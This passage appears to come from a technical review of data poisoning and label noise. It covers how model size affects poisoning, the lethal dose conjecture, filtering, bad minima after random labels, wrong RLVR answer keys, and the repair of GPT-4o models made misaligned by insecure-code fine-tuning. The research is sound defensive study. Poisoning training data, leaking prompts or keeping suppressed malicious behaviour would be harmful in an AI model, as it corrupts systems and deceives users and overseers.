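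In Google's Gemma-2 family, larger models probably learn less from the poisoned data, which is the opposite of the overall trend. The 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of that size, so the reversal may be due to an unusually vulnerable small model rather than unusually resistant large ones. Without Gemma-2, the overall trend is statistically significant for all three behaviours after five passes through the training data. Bowen and colleagues note that their lowest poisoned share, 0.5%, may be far higher than an attacker could achieve on the public web. They also trained the open models with a form of LoRA, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

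In pretraining, the effect of model size is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable only to poisoning that made them leak their prompts. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poisoning shifted base models of different sizes by similar amounts, but fine-tuning removed more of the shift from larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

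Souly and colleagues think their result is compatible with larger models being more susceptible to poisoning. Their larger models needed no more poisoned documents than the smaller ones, despite seeing far more clean text. If clean text dilutes the poison even slightly, the larger models must have learned more from each poisoned document to be affected as much. Size may have made no difference if clean text doesn't dilute the poison at all.

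## How the difficulty of the task changes the tolerable amount

A network needs only a few photographs to learn to tell a deer from a ship, but many more to tell apart two similar species of deer. Almost any small part of a dataset can teach the easy distinction, so an attacker has to spoil a lot of the data to stop the network from learning it. The hard distinction depends on much more of the data, so spoiling a small share may be enough to block it.

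### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, turned this idea into a formula. Suppose the best possible learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular picture reliably. They conjecture that, with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than about

N / n

poisoned ones. For a training set of 50,000 pictures, that gives 1,000 poisoned examples (2%) if n is 50, and 10 (0.02%) if n is 5,000. The formula leaves out constant factors, so the true limits could be several times higher or lower. The comparison means more than either number: a task that needs 100 times as many clean examples should tolerate about a hundredth as many poisoned ones.

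The attacker knows how clean examples are distributed and can add and remove examples. The attack succeeds if the learner does no better than guessing on the chosen picture. Each picture has its own n, so some pictures are easier to attack than others. Among handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues expect 1s to be less vulnerable than 6s, 8s and 9s, which look more alike.

If 1,000 of 50,000 training examples are poisoned, a random sample of 50 contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs 50 clean examples can't count on getting them from a sample that size.

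A stronger argument compares two possible worlds, much as Kearns and Li's proof did. Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a rare species, which is a deer in one world and a horse in the other, and the worlds are otherwise identical. A learner needs about 1,000 clean pictures to have a 63% chance of seeing the species at least once. In a dataset of 50,000, the species appears about 50 times, so an attacker who relabels those 50 pictures makes the data look as if they came from the other world. The species' rarity therefore both slows learning and reduces the number of labels an attacker has to change.

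Wang and colleagues proved results of this kind for three simplified tasks:

- **Matching groups to names.** The pictures are already sorted perfectly into k groups, and the learner only has to find out which class name belongs to which group. It needs on the order of k clean examples, and poisoning about N/k examples defeats it.
- **Pure memorisation.** Each of m possible inputs has a label unrelated to the others. The learner needs on the order of m examples, and about N/m poisoned ones defeat it.
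- **Gaussian classes.** Each class is a round cloud of points, densest at its centre. If a test point is only slightly closer to its own class's centre than to the next one, the learner needs more clean examples and the attacker needs fewer poisoned ones.

These proofs give a minimum for n. A learner can easily get close to that minimum when matching groups or memorising. For Gaussian classes it may need more examples, and then N/n poisoned examples might not be enough. The paper only conjectures that the rule holds for real photographs.

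A simple count also suggests that the rule is too pessimistic when even the clean labels are unreliable. Suppose each clean label has a 55% chance of being right. A majority vote then needs about 160 labels to be right nine times in ten, so the rule allows one poisoned label per 160, or about 6,250 in a million. But about 550,000 of the million labels would be correct, and an attacker would have to change 50,000 of them to produce a tie, eight times as many as the rule allows. If each clean label has only a 50.5% chance of being right, the attacker would have to change about 80 times as many as the rule allows. This ratio keeps growing as the clean labels get less reliable, so multiplying the rule's limit by a fixed constant can't correct it.

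The conjecture concerns the best possible defence. Ordinary training can fail much sooner, as it did when 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish, however much clean text there was. One defence that comes close to N/n is to split the data into parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. A poisoned example affects only the model trained on its part. If 150 of 250 models vote "deer" and 60 vote "horse", an attacker has to change at least 45 votes, which takes at least 45 poisoned examples. When each model needs less data, the data can be split into more parts, which gives more votes.

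Wang and colleagues tested this by training on a wider variety of altered copies of each picture. Their networks needed half as much CIFAR-10 data for the same accuracy, and the number of poisoned examples the vote was guaranteed to withstand roughly doubled. On a traffic-sign dataset, the networks needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the guaranteed number more than tripled. This is good evidence that learning from less data helps a defence, but it doesn't test the claim that no defence can do better.

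### What makes a dataset robust for linear models

The conjecture is hard to apply because n is usually unknown. Suya, Zhang and colleagues looked for properties that are easier to measure in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023). They studied linear models, which add up weighted features and choose between two classes based on the total. Their attacker can only add examples and wants to raise the overall error. The table shows the damage from the most damaging of several known attacks when the number of poisoned examples equaled 3% of the number of clean ones.

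| Dataset | Error with clean data | Increase from poisoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| Adult (personal income) | 21.5% | 3.2 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 |
| Dogfish (dogs and fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 |

In these results, a model's accuracy before poisoning is a poor guide to how much poisoning harms it. Removing the 3% of emails closest to the boundary between the classes made the Enron task almost trivial, but poisoning still raised the error by 33 percentage points. The Adult model was wrong about a fifth of the time before poisoning, and poisoning hardly made it worse.

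Three other properties fit the results better: how far apart the two class averages are, how much each class varies, and how extreme a poisoned example can be. All three are measured along the direction the model uses to separate the classes. The class averages were 6.9 standard deviations apart for 6s and 9s, compared with 1.2 for Enron.

A bound proved by Suya and colleagues shows why extreme examples matter:

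error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + ε × (largest possible loss on a poisoned example),

where ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, and both losses are those of the model trained on clean data. If the clean loss is 0.05 and no permitted example can have a loss above 2, then 3% poison can't push the error above 11%. If an example can have a loss of 20, the bound is 65%, which is no protection at all. Well-separated classes with little variation keep the clean loss low.

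These properties correlate with robustness, but across only seven datasets, two of them versions of Enron, so they may not be the cause. Filtering out extreme examples did reduce the poisoned model's error on Enron, but only from 34.8% to 28.8%.

### Easier tasks can lose more accuracy

Experiments with more natural errors seem to contradict the lethal dose conjecture. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) trained models on part of each dataset and used them as simulated annotators for the rest. These annotators made most of their mistakes on difficult pictures, and their errors resembled human errors slightly more than random label flips did.

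With clean labels, one network reached 97.8% accuracy at telling cats from dogs, and another reached 87.7% on PatchCamelyon, a two-class set of lymph-node tissue images. As the labels got worse, accuracy fell faster on cats and dogs, the easier task. The two tasks used different networks, which could explain some of the difference. But Gu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used a single type of network on three sets of 20 classes from CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy was 79.9%, 65.2% and 55.4%.

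They suggest that the classes in a hard task already overlap, so a few more mislabeled pictures change little. Part of the pattern may instead reflect how far accuracy can fall on each task. Guessing among 20 classes gives 5% accuracy, so the easiest CIFAR-100 task can lose 75 points before it reaches that level, and the hardest only 50. If wrong labels removed the same fraction of each network's accuracy above chance, the easiest task would lose 1.5 times as many points as the hardest. The study also measured noise by how much the annotators disagreed, which can differ from the contamination rate because annotators can agree on a wrong answer.

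The results don't really conflict with the conjecture, which is about how many examples an ideal attacker needs to spoil one answer. Gu and colleagues measured how many points ordinary labeling mistakes take off average accuracy. Suppose such mistakes lower accuracy from 98% to 92% on an easy task and from 88% to 85% on a hard one. The easy task loses twice as many points, but it is the only one of the two that meets a 90% accuracy requirement.

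"Difficulty" also means different things in the two cases. Ambiguous pictures can keep the best possible accuracy on a task low, even if a network learns all there is to learn from a few hundred examples. In the conjecture, difficulty means the number of examples needed.

Two other results from Gu and colleagues fit that view. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, which should need fewer new examples, lost accuracy more slowly on CIFAR-10 and on images of cats and dogs. Pretraining didn't help with tissue images, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Wrong labels also did more damage when one class was much rarer than the other, which left few correct examples of the rarer class.

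### Tolerance by model and subject in RLVR

For a language model, the difficulty of a subject depends partly on what the model learned in pretraining. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, science and algorithmic puzzles. Pretraining text usually contains a lot of mathematics, a moderate amount of science and few such puzzles.

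They had each model try every problem 16 times and kept only the problems it solved at least once but not every time. They then replaced up to 90% of the answer keys with the model's own most common wrong answer, usually in a set of 2,048 problems. With up to 30% wrong keys, most combinations of model and subject did about as well as with clean keys, but above 30% the results varied between combinations.

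The table compares this tolerance with how quickly training reward saturated in separate runs on only eight problems with correct keys. Rahman and colleagues define saturation as the first update at which the average reward reaches 99% of its maximum.

| Model | Subject | Updates to saturation | With wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | mathematics | 302 | keeps its gains up to 70% |
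| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | science | 268 | keeps its gains up to 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | mathematics | 170 | keeps its gains up to 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | science | 161 | keeps its gains up to 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | puzzles | 150 | worse from 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | science | 61 | worse from 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | mathematics | 55 | worse from 50% |

A model that keeps its gains has still improved, but wrong answer keys may have made the improvement smaller. In mathematics, Zhu and Kang found harm at 10% wrong keys, and it grew as the share of wrong keys rose.

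The faster learners cope worse, possibly because they rely more on memorising the answers to the training problems. A model can also raise its reward by reasoning better, but that takes longer and doesn't help it match a wrong answer key, whereas memorisation works just as well when the key is wrong. Llama's reward on mathematics rose almost identically at every contamination rate, which suggests that it was mostly memorising.

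The link between difficulty and tolerance is weaker than it appears in the averages. Qwen on puzzles saturated at almost the same point as the general-purpose Qwen on science, yet it tolerated fewer wrong answer keys. The results cover only two model families, so some other difference between Qwen and Llama could also explain the link.

The number of correct answer keys left explains part of the pattern. Eight problems were enough to raise Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 by 29.7 points, and a set of 2,048 problems with 70% wrong keys still has about 614 correct keys. Llama needed at least 512 problems to improve meaningfully on new questions. It did worse when half the keys were wrong, even though 1,024 were still correct, so the wrong keys themselves must have done harm.

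#### Reasoning that supports the answer

Rahman and colleagues first checked whether the models that failed gave answers with too little variety, but Llama's answers on mathematics were more varied than Qwen's. Llama did much worse than Qwen when another language model judged whether the written reasoning supported the final answer, even when that answer was correct. This fits the memorisation explanation, although people checked the judge's verdicts only on a small scale.

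The researchers then tried to make a Llama model more tolerant of wrong answer keys before reinforcement learning. They trained the 3-billion-parameter base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full worked reasoning. When 70% of the answer keys were wrong, this version improved the most. The version fine-tuned on final solutions without the reasoning improved modestly, and neither kind of fine-tuning helped much without the mathematical text.

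The paper's main conclusion is that training on written reasoning is necessary. That conclusion fits its experiments with very few problems better than its experiments with wrong answer keys, where the mathematical text seems to have mattered more. Whichever mattered more, the paper gives stronger evidence than the comparison between Qwen and Llama, because its models started from the same weights. Contamination that ruins training for one model can be tolerable for a better-prepared version of that model.

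All these figures come from problems that the models could already solve some of the time. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in 16 attempts, so Rahman and colleagues used larger models for the puzzles. The results provide little evidence about the effect of wrong keys on problems far beyond a model's ability.

### Why filters confuse hard examples with wrong labels

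If hard tasks tolerate fewer wrong labels, filtering the data more strictly may help, but it can also remove correctly labelled pictures of rare animals. A filter, like adversarial training, can confuse these with mislabelled pictures because the network learns both late and gives their labels a low probability.

Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, measured the confusion between hard and mislabeled samples by making some classes in a 200-class image dataset harder. In one version, the hardest classes had a sixteenth as many images as the easiest, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. The table compares three filters on this version by the accuracy of a network trained on the images each filter kept.

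| Filter | Wrong labels removed | Hard examples kept | Wrong labels in the remaining data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the network agreed with the label | 88% | 0.3% | 5% | 25.3% |
| An earlier method using distances between pictures | 30% | 73% | 23% | 32.1% |
| Forouzesh and Thiran's method | 46% | 61% | 17% | 34.9% |

The filter that removed the most wrong labels also removed nearly all the hard examples and gave the worst result of the three. The earlier distance-based method left a slightly higher share of wrong labels than before filtering, but accuracy was 7 points higher. Both filters kept a similar number of correctly labelled pictures (about 14,900 and 14,200), so the amount of correct data can't explain the difference. The test set contained every class equally often, so losing the rare classes lowered accuracy considerably.

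Forouzesh and Thiran filter pictures using both the network's agreement with each label and the picture's distance from the average of its labelled class. They measure that distance inside the network when training accuracy reaches 50%. Hard pictures of deer tend to move towards other deer during training, while a ship labelled "deer" often doesn't. On CIFAR-10N's human labels, about 9% of which are wrong, their method discarded 10% of the pictures and reached 89.9% accuracy. Filtering by agreement alone discarded 46% and reached 83.6%.

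The harm from losing hard examples depends on why they are hard. When the hard classes were more varied instead of rarer, the agreement filter kept 41% of the hard examples and was only 1 point behind. When the hard pictures were close to the boundary between classes, it kept 59% and was 0.7 points behind. The study compared the filters with each other but not with training on the unfiltered data, so it doesn't show how much any of them helped.

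#### When dropping hard examples helps

Preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt labeled to show which is better, gave the opposite result. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked such pairs by how badly models trained on the rest of the data predicted the label, then dropped the hardest half. Mistral-7B's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 28.9% of the time after training on the easier half and 12.5% after training on everything. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 25.3% and 15.5%. Longer answers account for some of this, but the gains remained when the scoring corrected for length.

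Wrong labels probably weren't the main problem with the hardest pairs. When Gao and colleagues reversed only the labels that contradicted a separate model's scores, Mistral's win rate rose from 12.5% to just 13.1%. This suggests that fixing wrong labels does little, unless the scoring model missed most of them. Reversing all the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help either, but that is weaker evidence because it could only have helped if most of those labels were wrong. If a third were wrong, reversing them all would leave two thirds wrong. A wrong majority was also less likely because they ran this test on the cleaner of their two datasets.

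Gao and colleagues argue that the hardest pairs were beyond the models' ability. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion, which supports this. However, their score is an average over 805 prompts, so it could hide the kind of losses on rare or difficult cases that the balanced picture test revealed. A filter also works best when it matches the model being trained. A 3-billion-parameter model's ranking of the pairs helped a 7-billion-parameter model somewhat, but less than the larger model's own ranking did.

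## Why a network that has fitted wrong labels can stay in a poor solution

If every wrong label in a training set is corrected, the old errors can't affect a network trained from scratch on the corrected set. Starting again is expensive, though, so a developer may prefer to keep training the existing network on the corrected labels. That network starts with weights that fitted the wrong labels, and it can learn every corrected label and still do badly on new pictures.

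### Random labels first, correct labels second

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested an extreme version of this. They made copies of each training picture, set a random subset of each copy's pixels to zero, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies until it fitted the labels, then continued training it on the original pictures with their correct labels. For comparison, they trained a network of the same type from random weights on the correct labels alone. They trained both networks with plain SGD and no regularisation.

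On CIFAR-10, both versions of ResNet18 eventually fitted all the correct training labels. On new images, the version that started fresh scored 84.8%, while the version that had first learned random labels scored 56.0%. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four types of network on four image datasets, with the loss of accuracy reaching about 40% on CIFAR-100.

Both networks reached a "global minimum", a setting of the weights with the lowest possible training error, so training error can't distinguish the good solution from the bad one. Training speed can't either, because the networks fitted the correct labels equally fast from both starting points. Small pixel changes designed to fool the network caused more mistakes in the bad solutions.

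These starting points were much worse than careless labelling would normally produce. Every label was random, so about 90% were wrong, and the damage grew with the number of randomly labelled copies of each picture. The experiment doesn't show how much harm remains after correcting a dataset with 5% or 10% wrong labels.

### Why SGD stops at the nearest fit

When training switches to the correct labels, the network gets about nine in ten of them wrong, so the examples produce large updates to its weights. Once it gives "deer" a probability of 99% for a photograph of a deer, the update from that photograph is scaled by only 1 − 0.99, or 0.01, whether the network recognises the antlers or relies on an odd patch of background.

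A large network has many settings of its weights that fit all the training labels. SGD changes the weights in small steps, and the gradient is almost zero once the network reaches one of these settings, so training tends to stop at a fit close to where it started. If the network started from a solution for random labels, it keeps most of that solution and adds corrections.

The distances the networks moved in training support this explanation. Liu and colleagues calculated each distance as the change in the weights divided by the size of the final weights. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 moved 0.95 from a fresh start to fit the correct labels and 0.87 to fit random ones. It moved only 0.21 from the random-label solution to fit the correct labels. DenseNet40 moved further than the other networks in this last step on every dataset (0.35 to 0.54), and it lost less accuracy than they did.

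A penalty on large weights keeps changing the network after it has fitted the labels, because it shrinks every weight towards zero whether or not the network's answers are right. In the CIFAR experiments, the penalty was 0.0005 and the learning rate was 0.1 for the first 150 passes through the data. If the penalty adds 0.0005 times each weight to its gradient, as is usual, every update shrinks the weights by 0.005%, or about 2% per pass. Over 150 passes, a weight used only to fit the random labels would shrink to about 5% of its original size, while training on the correct labels would keep restoring the weights needed to fit them.

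Data augmentation trains the network on randomly shifted and mirrored versions of each picture. A network that recognises a deer by a few odd pixels will often get the shifted version wrong, so the error rises again and training continues.

The table shows ResNet18's accuracy on new CIFAR-10 pictures after training on the correct labels.

| Added to plain SGD | Fresh start | Start from random labels |
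|---|---|---|
| nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With all three additions, the distance from the random-label solution rose from 0.21 to 12.4. Liu and colleagues divided this distance by the size of the final weights, which the penalty had probably shrunk, so the increase overstates how far the network moved.

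Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisation helps SGD find good solutions, as well as choosing between solutions that fit equally well. The momentum result complicates that conclusion, because momentum nearly closed the gap on its own, though it doesn't favour simpler models in any obvious way. Momentum carries part of each update into the next. At the setting they used (0.9), repeated pushes in the same direction add up to steps ten times as large, which may be enough to carry SGD past the nearest fit. Liu and colleagues accept that an unusually high learning rate could free plain SGD from a poor solution, and they leave open exactly how regularisation frees it.

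### Fresh label noise can free a network

Adding more wrong labels can also get a network out of such a solution if those labels keep changing. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, started with a ResNet18 that had learned random CIFAR-10 labels and then the correct ones. It fitted the training set perfectly but scored 48% on new pictures. They continued training without augmentation or a weight penalty, and flipped each label with a probability of 20% each time it was used. The network came within 1% of the accuracy that ordinary SGD reached from a fresh start.

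Plain SGD would have left the network in the poor solution. The weights normally jitter because each batch of examples moves them in a slightly different direction, but once the network fits every label perfectly, no example changes them. Randomly changing some labels on each pass brings the jitter back. The network can't memorise these changes, because a deer labelled "ship" in one pass will probably be labelled "deer" again in the next. At a "sharp" solution, even small changes to the weights raise the error a lot, and the corrections that follow move the weights, on average, towards flatter solutions, where the same changes raise it less.

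Damian and colleagues proved that SGD with fresh label noise behaves approximately as if it were minimising

training error + λ × sharpness, with λ = η × σ² / B,

where η is the learning rate, σ² is the strength of the noise and B is the number of examples in a batch. Doubling the learning rate doubles the preference for flat solutions, and momentum of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The proof says nothing directly about accuracy on new pictures. In the experiments, flatter solutions did score better, but those cover one type of network, one dataset and three runs per setting.

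### When random labels help

Training a network on random labels can help it learn faster in later training. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained VGG16, an image network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then on 25,000 different pictures. In one set-up, it learned the second set faster than a fresh network did. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, it learned more slowly. Across their many experiments, training on random labels first very often sped up later training and rarely slowed it down.

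The benefit comes mostly from the early layers. Whatever the labels are, the first layer's weights come to vary along the same main directions as small patches of the pictures do. Maennel and colleagues proved this for idealised inputs and observed it in real networks. They then used the pictures, without any labels, to build starting weights with the same statistics. When they set three layers of a small network this way, it reached 40% test accuracy after 100 updates, compared with 31% from ordinary starting weights. After 1,000 updates, the lead had shrunk to 3 percentage points.

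The harm comes from the later layers, which specialise in the random labels. After the switch, many of their units respond to far fewer pictures. Training can't directly adjust a unit that outputs zero for every picture, so the unit may never recover. Wider networks were harmed less, presumably because they had enough working units left.

These findings are compatible with the 2019 experiment, in which SGD reached bad solutions. Maennel and colleagues mainly studied training speed. They used different pictures in the two phases and scaled the weights back to their original size before the second phase. Even so, in both VGG16 set-ups just described, final accuracy with correct labels was lower than from a fresh start.

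How long a network trains on random labels may matter too. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the inner layers of networks fitted to random labels used many more independent directions than those of networks fitted to true labels. The inner layers also became aligned with both kinds of label, but the alignment with random labels disappeared as training went on. A short period of training on random labels might therefore produce the useful alignment without the additional directions, though the study didn't test later training on correct labels.

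### Lasting damage from correct labels

Early training can do lasting damage even when all the labels are right. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, blurred the CIFAR-10 pictures at the start of training and then gave the network 160 passes through the sharp originals. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times as high as without it. They call this early phase a critical period, after the phase in which an untreated cataract can permanently damage a child's sight.

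They also tried a labelling error, shuffling the class names so that every deer might become a "horse" and every horse a "ship". The network recovered quickly once it got the correct names. Perfectly consistent errors like this do the most damage while they are in the data, but the network still has to learn to tell the ten classes apart, so afterwards it may need to change little more than its last layer. Consistent errors could thus be easier to undo than random ones. That wouldn't apply to annotators who call both deer and horses "horse", since their labels give a network no reason to learn the difference.

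The effect of a stronger weight penalty seems to depend on what the network has to recover from. It helped networks recover from random labels, but it lengthened the critical period for blurred images. Achille and colleagues suggest that the penalty slows training and limits how far the higher layers can adapt to the blur, which makes the lower layers more likely to keep learning.

Newer work suggests that the damage is less permanent than the term "critical period" implies. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with ResNet18. The learning rate fell by 3% after each pass, so after 100 blurred passes it was below 5% of its starting value, and training on sharp pictures could change the weights only slowly. Resetting the learning rate to its original value removed most of the damage. But the falling rate can't be the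 whole explanation, because Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate. Pawlak suggests that a low constant rate can also trap a network.

A related problem arises when a developer trains a network on the data available so far and continues when more arrives. Ash and Adams showed in 2020 that this "warm start" can lead to lower final accuracy than training on all the data from the beginning. Pawlak tested a version in which the network first trained on only 1,000 correctly labelled pictures, 2% of the training set. This did more harm than the blurred and otherwise damaged pictures he tried, but resetting the learning rate removed the harm completely. Fitting a small set too closely can evidently leave a network in a poor solution even if every label is correct.

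Resetting the learning rate may work less well when the problem affects only a few classes. When Pawlak damaged only the pictures of some classes, the network kept confusing those classes afterwards, though its overall accuracy could remain high. This is only indirect evidence about labelling errors, because he changed the pictures and not the labels. Still, a developer who corrects a mistake confined to deer should check the accuracy on deer separately.

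"Loss of plasticity" usually refers to a network becoming worse at learning new tasks, which Dohare and colleagues reported in 2024 can happen gradually when networks are trained on a long series of tasks. In the random-label experiment, SGD learned all the corrected labels as fast as from a fresh start, but what it learned didn't carry over to new pictures. Critical periods are a third phenomenon, which depends on when the bad data arrive. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found them even in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, with stronger effects in deeper networks.

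### Tests on transformers

Most of this evidence comes from image networks that are small by current standards. Language models use a different design, the transformer, and the newer tests on transformers cover only parts of the question.

In the closest experiment, from *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026), Liu, Goel and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime. It learned faster if it had first trained on random labels. They explain a similar effect in simpler networks by the growth of the output layer's weights during training on random labels. Larger output weights increase the gradients that reach the first layer, where the network has to find the pattern. Choosing better initial weight sizes or learning rates for each layer gave much of the same benefit without random labels. The experiment measured how quickly the network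 learned an artificial task, so we can't conclude from it whether a language model would end up in a poor solution after fitting wrong answers.

*Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) started image classifiers from the weights of a language model. With 15% random labels, they scored 77.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.0% from a random start. When all the labels were random, they fitted 93.9% of the training labels, compared with 34.2% from a random start. Random labels can only be memorised, so pretraining seems to have made memorisation much easier here, although the paper treats the result as a sign of better learning. This could make it easier for a model to fit wrong labels.

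Transformers can also lose plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained GPT-style models on text in a series of languages. The models had 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Models of every size eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, which the researchers had held back as a test. Larger models lasted longer, but doubling the size less than doubled the time before the decline began. The problem also appeared when the mix of languages stayed the same throughout, so abrupt changes of task aren't the only cause.

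Over a shorter period, a transformer can lose little of its ability to learn. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on mathematics, then programming, then general questions, with 20 passes through each dataset. The later tasks became only mildly harder to fit. Neither study used wrong labels, so they show how long training can affect a transformer's ability to learn, but not whether wrong labels increase the damage.

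### When reinforcement learning has nothing to correct

In supervised training, a correct label changes the network most when the network gets the answer wrong. In RLVR, a correct answer key may not change the network at all, because GRPO makes no update for a question when all the answers earn the same reward. This is harmless when every answer is right, but it leaves the network uncorrected when every answer is wrong.

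Suppose the key to a question was wrongly 15, and training has made the model write 15 almost every time. Someone then corrects the key to 12. If all eight answers in a group are 15, all eight now earn 0, and the model learns nothing from the correction. It has to write 12 by chance first. If it does so with probability q, the chance of at least one right answer in a group of eight is

1 − (1 − q)^8.

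If each sampled answer has probability q of being right, a group of eight has a 7.7% chance of containing a right answer when q is 1%, but only a 0.8% chance when q is 0.1%. A single right answer in a group gets a large advantage, so recovery could be fast once it begins, and progress on other questions may make the right answer more likely. But if q is 0.001%, only about one group in 12,500 will contain a right answer.

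A model can reach this state without any answer key. In label-free training, its most common answer to each question serves as the label, and answers that agree with it earn the reward. This often helps at first. Later, the self-assessed reward can continue to rise while accuracy falls, until the model gives the same answer to every question. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, a study from October 2026, examined how this happens in a simplified mathematical model with two possible answers and three attempts per question. If the model gives an answer with probability p, the average push towards that answer is proportional to

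p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1).

The push is positive when p is above one half, so it raises the probability of whichever answer the model already rates more likely, right or wrong. It is 0.058 at a probability of 62%, peaks at 0.096 at 79%, and falls to 0.001 at 99.9%, by which point the model has almost stopped changing.

This explains why wrong answers can become fixed, but not why all the questions end up with the same answer. For that, Ding adds a shared parameter that moves every question towards the same answer. Each question's own parameter gets only its share of the training, while the shared one collects pushes from all N questions. A small accidental lean towards one answer can therefore grow while the model is still unsure about many questions. With more questions, each takes longer to settle, so the lean has more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely when

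λ² × N × ln(0.096 / starting push)

exceeds about 2.6, where λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect. If λ is 0.1 and the starting probability is 62%, the formula gives about 510 questions. In simulations, the dividing line was at 536.

At the start of these simulations, the model's preferred answers were right for 80% of the questions. In runs that collapsed, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, while the self-assessed reward rose to 0.999. Near the threshold for collapse, chance determined which runs with identical settings collapsed. The outcome was settled within about the first 100 of 300 passes.

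This finding about early, lasting collapse comes from the simplified model, and Ding tested no pretrained language model. A small transformer trained to compare sums of digits also collapsed in a similar way. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented this in every run, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory did not reliably predict which transformers would fail. One that looked safe at the start collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The simulations used the self-assessed reward throughout, so they don't show whether switching to correct answer keys would reverse a collapse.

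Ding also tried a regularisation bonus for using both answers equally often across the questions. In the simulations, it prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the transformer, it kept the two answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network sorted the questions by a pattern unrelated to the task.

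## Whether later clean training repairs a language model

Image networks that have fitted random labels can stay in a poor solution after the labels are corrected, but language models that have turned malicious after fine-tuning on wrong answers seem much easier to repair. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it on secure code in batches of four examples. After 35 updates, only 0.1% of its answers to their 44 test questions were misaligned, a single borderline case. They count this as 120 examples, although 35 batches of four make 140. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of updates.

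The repair used 140 examples and the bad training used 6,000, but the difference is smaller when measured in updates. At Wang and colleagues' usual setting of 64 examples per update, the bad training took about 94 updates, and the repair took more than a third as many. The persona explanation also predicts a fast repair, because if the bad data mostly made the model more likely to write as one kind of character, clean data only have to reverse that change.

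Other results from the same experiment suggest that the repair was incomplete. Wang and colleagues ran a wider test of 179 prompts. Their baseline was a model fine-tuned only on secure code, because some faults, such as making up facts, become more common after any fine-tuning. Every kind of bad behaviour became rarer during the repair with secure code, but some kinds were still more common than in the baseline model after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Its toxic persona feature became less active but did not return to its original level.

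### Suppressing a behaviour and removing it

Training has removed a behaviour if the model is no more likely to show it, in any situation, than a model that never saw the bad data. It has only suppressed the behaviour if the model behaves well on the test questions but still misbehaves elsewhere, so ordinary test questions can't show which has happened.

A rough calculation shows what suppression might look like. Dubiński and colleagues cite the finding that GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts resembled the training data. In odds (the chance of an event divided by the chance of its not happening), those rates are 0.25 and 1.86, so the resemblance multiplied the odds by about 7.4. Suppose later clean training lowers the general tendency to misbehave but leaves this multiplier unchanged. If ordinary questions then produced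 0.1% misaligned answers, prompts resembling the bad data would produce about 0.7%, so misbehaviour would be rare on both but code would still make it more likely.

Dubiński and colleagues came close to testing whether later clean training repairs a model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. After 10,000, only 0.1% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, and its score on a test of truthfulness was normal. But when they asked for the answer inside a Python template, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, compared with none from a GPT-4o that had not been trained on the insecure code.

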